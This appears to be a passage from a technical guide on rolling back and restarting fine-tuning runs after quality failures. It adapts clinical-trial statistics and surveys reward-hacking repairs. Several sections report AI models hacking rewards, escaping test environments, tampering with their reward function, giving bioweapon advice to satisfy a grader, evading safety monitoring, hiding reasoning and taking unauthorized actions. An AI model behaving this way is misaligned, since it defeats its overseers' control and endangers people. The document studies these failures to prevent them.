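The 0.71 figure is probably too extreme. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, showed that leaving out stopped trials makes a treatment look worse than it is, while including every trial gives the right average. But some exaggeration remains even when the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and found that the true reduction in risk was about two-thirds of the reduction observed at an early stop. The typical overestimate was 14.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for significant results in similar trials that ran to their planned end. The treatment was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of the stopped trials, so results from an early stop were much more likely to be wrong about the size of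 the effect than about its direction.

A halted training run, like a trial stopped for futility, tends to make performance look worse than it is. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for reasons of futility*, cite their earlier theoretical work showing that such trials underestimate the treatment's effect. Goodman and colleagues are right that such errors can cancel out over many trials, but that doesn't help a team with one halted run.

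### Choosing a checkpoint to return to

Reverting to an earlier checkpoint is usually better than trying to repair the model with more training, since Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimized models did not recover even with new reward models. Choosing which checkpoint to use is harder than deciding to revert.

After a halt, the team can return to the last checkpoint that passed, but it may already be damaged. Suppose each check catches a decline four times out of five, and declines are equally likely to begin in any interval. If a real decline caused the halt, there is about a 20% chance that it began before that checkpoint. Going back one more check reduces the chance of damage to 4%, but discards another 10 hours of training, worth $100,000. Judging the last passing checkpoint again on 1,000 new prompts costs $5,000. If it passes again, the chance that it is damaged falls to about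 5%, so the team should retest it before going back further.

If the problem is a visible habit, such as adding notes to a reviewer, the team can often tell more precisely when it began. The team can search the saved answers for these notes and go back to a checkpoint from before they became common.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score introduces *selection error*, because a top score is partly luck. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true win rate of 55% against the starting model. With 1,000 comparisons each, a typical set of scores is 53.2%, 54.2%, 55.0%, 55.8% and 56.8%. On average, the best score is 1.8 points (1.16 standard errors) too high. With ten checkpoints, it would be 2.4 points too high.

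Returning to the 56.8% checkpoint does no harm, because all five checkpoints are equally good. But 56.8% is too high a standard for the restarted run, because it is the highest of five scores. A new checkpoint of the same quality will score lower five times out of six, since each of the six scores is equally likely to be the highest. A test for a difference between the two scores, with a nominal 5% error rate, will falsely show a decline 17% of the time.

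The shrinkage that Goodman and colleagues recommend gives a more realistic figure:

corrected best score = average score + B × (best score − average score)

B = 1 − SE² / variance of the scores (or zero, if that is negative)

The five scores above vary no more than chance would predict, so B is zero and the corrected score is 55%. If they were twice as spread out, the best score would be 58.6%, B would be about 0.68 and the corrected score would be about 57.4%. Five scores give only a rough estimate of the variance, so it is safer to judge the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. The restarted run should also keep a fixed reference checkpoint, for the reasons given earlier.

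Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, measured selection error in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. When they picked the best of three models on 256 questions, the winner scored 1.3 to 3.3 points higher on those questions than on separate test questions. After they trained the winner further, its change in accuracy looked 1.1 to 1.8 points worse on the original questions than it really was.

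That error is useful when a team is deciding whether to approve an upgrade, because it makes approval harder. Chen and Li prove that a team can reuse the old questions in an exact McNemar test and still approve a useless upgrade at most 5% of the time. With reuse, 256 new evaluations produce 256 pairs of answers instead of 128, because the old model's answers already have grades.

A check for harm has the opposite problem, because the winner's inflated score makes a healthy successor look worse. The proof also holds only if the team chooses the training recipe, data and random seeds before seeing the results on the reused questions. A repair designed after studying a failed check violates that condition, so the restarted run needs new questions.

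### Finding the cause

To test a suspected cause, the team can train two short runs from the chosen checkpoint, one with the suspected tasks and one without. If the habit appears only in the run with those tasks, the team has probably found a cause, though it should repeat both runs with other random seeds. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which may lead to better tools.

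Anthropic mainly suspects flawed *training environments*. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model can use, and the program that scores it. Anthropic reports that environments that allow cheating, or that the model can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its own flawed environments. Models had exploited some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable. Anthropic then tested the resulting model in simulated scenarios, some based on real security incidents, in which another language model faked the results of every action.

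The model became strongly motivated to get high scores. It broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring to cheat. In the cybersecurity simulations, the original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

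This is good evidence that learning to cheat on training tasks can affect how a model behaves elsewhere, but it doesn't show how much damage one flawed environment does among thousands of sound ones. Anthropic's summary doesn't mention a control model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, so the extra training may explain some of the difference. Anthropic does not think cheating during training is the only cause of misalignment.

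Sometimes the cause is the company's development process. Anthropic found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. This could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two technical errors of this kind that affected Claude Opus 4.6. The more recent one also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos, and exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function. The post argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after noticing the earlier error.

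### The April freeze and the dismissed flags

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag, and problems accumulated faster than staff could fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and wrote a specification that every environment and reward had to meet. Meanwhile, the teams that owned the environments tested and repaired them.

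During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each had to be fixed and pass a new review before returning to training.

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to make its monitors more precise.

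A single false flag costs little. Suppose investigating a sound environment takes $500 of an engineer's time, and leaving a flawed one in training costs $20,000 on average. By the cost rule used earlier, a reviewer should dismiss a flag without investigation only if the chance of a real flaw is below 500/20,500, or about 2.4%. False flags, like false halts, do more harm when they lead people to stop taking the warnings seriously. If reviewers dismiss one correct flag in five, a monitor that catches 90% of flawed environments effectively catches only 72%.

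A second reviewer can estimate how many dismissals were wrong by re-examining a random sample of dismissed flags. If five out of 50 turn out to be real, the estimate is 10%, but with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

### Repairing the reward

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with the same reward risks the same failure. That checkpoint hasn't learned the shortcut yet, but the shortcut still gets as much reward as before. A different random seed may change when the model finds the shortcut, as Ye and Benton's runs suggest, but it doesn't remove the incentive to use it.

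*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more thorough approach, in which the developers repeatedly had an AI agent look for exploits in each environment before training and kept auditing the model's work for new ones during the run. When a grader confirmed that the model had cheated on an answer, they set that answer's reward to zero before calculating the average reward for its group of answers.

The order matters because this type of training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of four answers succeeds honestly, one cheats and two fail. If the honest answer and the cheat both get 1, the average is 0.5, and each is 0.5 above it. If the cheat gets 0 instead, the average drops to 0.25, so the honest answer is 0.75 above average and the cheat is 0.25 below.

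Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of answers throughout training, but that figure excludes cheating the grader missed, which still earned a reward. Punishing only the cheating a monitor detects could also teach the model to avoid detection. Anthropic considered this risk when it built a real-time monitor for its training environments, and modified the monitor to avoid rewarding evasion.

A repair that works at first may also fail later. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards by training new controllers from scratch in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. The controllers performed almost optimally in all three, but the blood-sugar controller got worse when its training ran much longer than the training used to repair the reward. The paper recommends using the same number of steps for both.

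Reward hacking can also disappear for a while and return. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found a three-phase pattern across the models it studied, in which reward hacking retreated and then rebounded. The rebound depended strongly on how little reward the models could earn legitimately during the retreat. A team should therefore check that the repaired tasks are solvable, and it shouldn't treat a few hours without reward hacking as proof that the repair worked.

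### Conditions for restarting

The team should write the restart conditions before it starts the repair, because a deadline will make almost any repair look good enough. For the example run, these would be reasonable:

- The chosen checkpoint passes a fresh check.
- A short run with the old reward reproduces the problem, and one with the new reward does not.
- A reviewer outside the training team has approved every changed task.
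- Evaluators have a new pool of sealed prompts.
- The retrained model passes a fresh check at the step where the old one failed.

The last condition applies after training has resumed, so the first restart is provisional. Someone outside the training team should approve the restart, as discussed in the previous section.

The repaired model needs to be tested on new prompts because engineers will have studied the failures on the old ones. Suppose the failed checkpoint won 450 of 1,000 comparisons, and the repair turns 100 of the losses into wins. The model now wins 55% on the old prompts, but if the repair doesn't generalize, it still wins only about 45% on new ones. The old prompts are still useful for checking that the known failures are fixed.

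A company can also restart in stages, as Anthropic did after the summer pause described in the previous section. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for manual review and others for an updated monitor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the pauses gave the company time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. A team with a quality problem could likewise restart with only the tasks it has cleared.

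Checks should be closer together after a restart. If a decline is now four times as likely per hour, the best interval between checks, by the earlier formula, falls from 10 hours to 5.

### Resetting the error budget

A run restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a changed reward is effectively a new run, so it can have a new 5% false alarm budget. If the example run returns to its 10-hour checkpoint and keeps its original schedule, four checks remain, and each gets 1.25%. The threshold falls slightly, from 2.33 to 2.24 standard errors, and the chance of catching a fall to 45% rises from 80% to 82%. The false alarm rate over the original and restarted runs together can then reach 10%, which is acceptable because a second decline is more likely than the first one was. A CUSUM restarts at zero, and an e-process restarts at $1.

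The reset must depend on a real rollback. Otherwise, a team whose CUSUM stood at 20, just below the limit of 24, could clear the score by announcing a restart. A team that decides the alarm was false and continues from the same point is still in the old run and has already used part of the budget.

Repeated restarts raise the chance that a failed repair passes the check, an error that the false alarm budget does not cover. A model still at a 45% win rate has about a 20% chance of passing an ordinary check. If a team tries three failed repairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 49%. Chen and Li similarly warn that controlling the error for one update does not limit the errors that build up over many.

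The team can deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each attempt. It sets a 5% limit on the chance of ever approving a model that is still at 45%, and allots half of that 5% to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts the team makes.

| Attempt | Chance of approving a model still at 45% | Wins needed out of 1,000 | Chance that a model equal to the reference passes |
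|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 482 | 88% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 486 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 490 | 75% |

A good repair will sometimes fail this test, and the risk is higher on later attempts. A team can reduce that risk by collecting more comparisons. After three failures, though, it should probably doubt its explanation of the cause before it blames the evaluators.

### Recording the decision

The reasons for stopping a trial are easily lost. Walter and colleagues reviewed 52 trials stopped for futility. Of these, 58% had no preset stopping rule, 29% didn't report who decided to stop, and half had no published protocol or registry entry that the reviewers could find.

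A fine-tuning team should record the result that triggered the halt and the fresh result separately, because the first is probably exaggerated. It should also record the checkpoint it returned to, the evidence for the cause, every change to the reward, every dismissed flag, and who approved the restart and why.

The company should include halted runs when it judges a training method. If eight runs finish with a 57% win rate and two halt at 45%, the method's average is 54.6%. Counting only the finished runs gives 57%, which overstates the method's performance. This is the reverse of the error Schou and Marschner found, because the missing runs here are the bad ones.

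The team should also add a permanent test for each failure. In a September 2026 follow-up, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the summer's incidents revealed. It has since added tests aimed at those behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The team should keep such tests separate from the sealed prompts.
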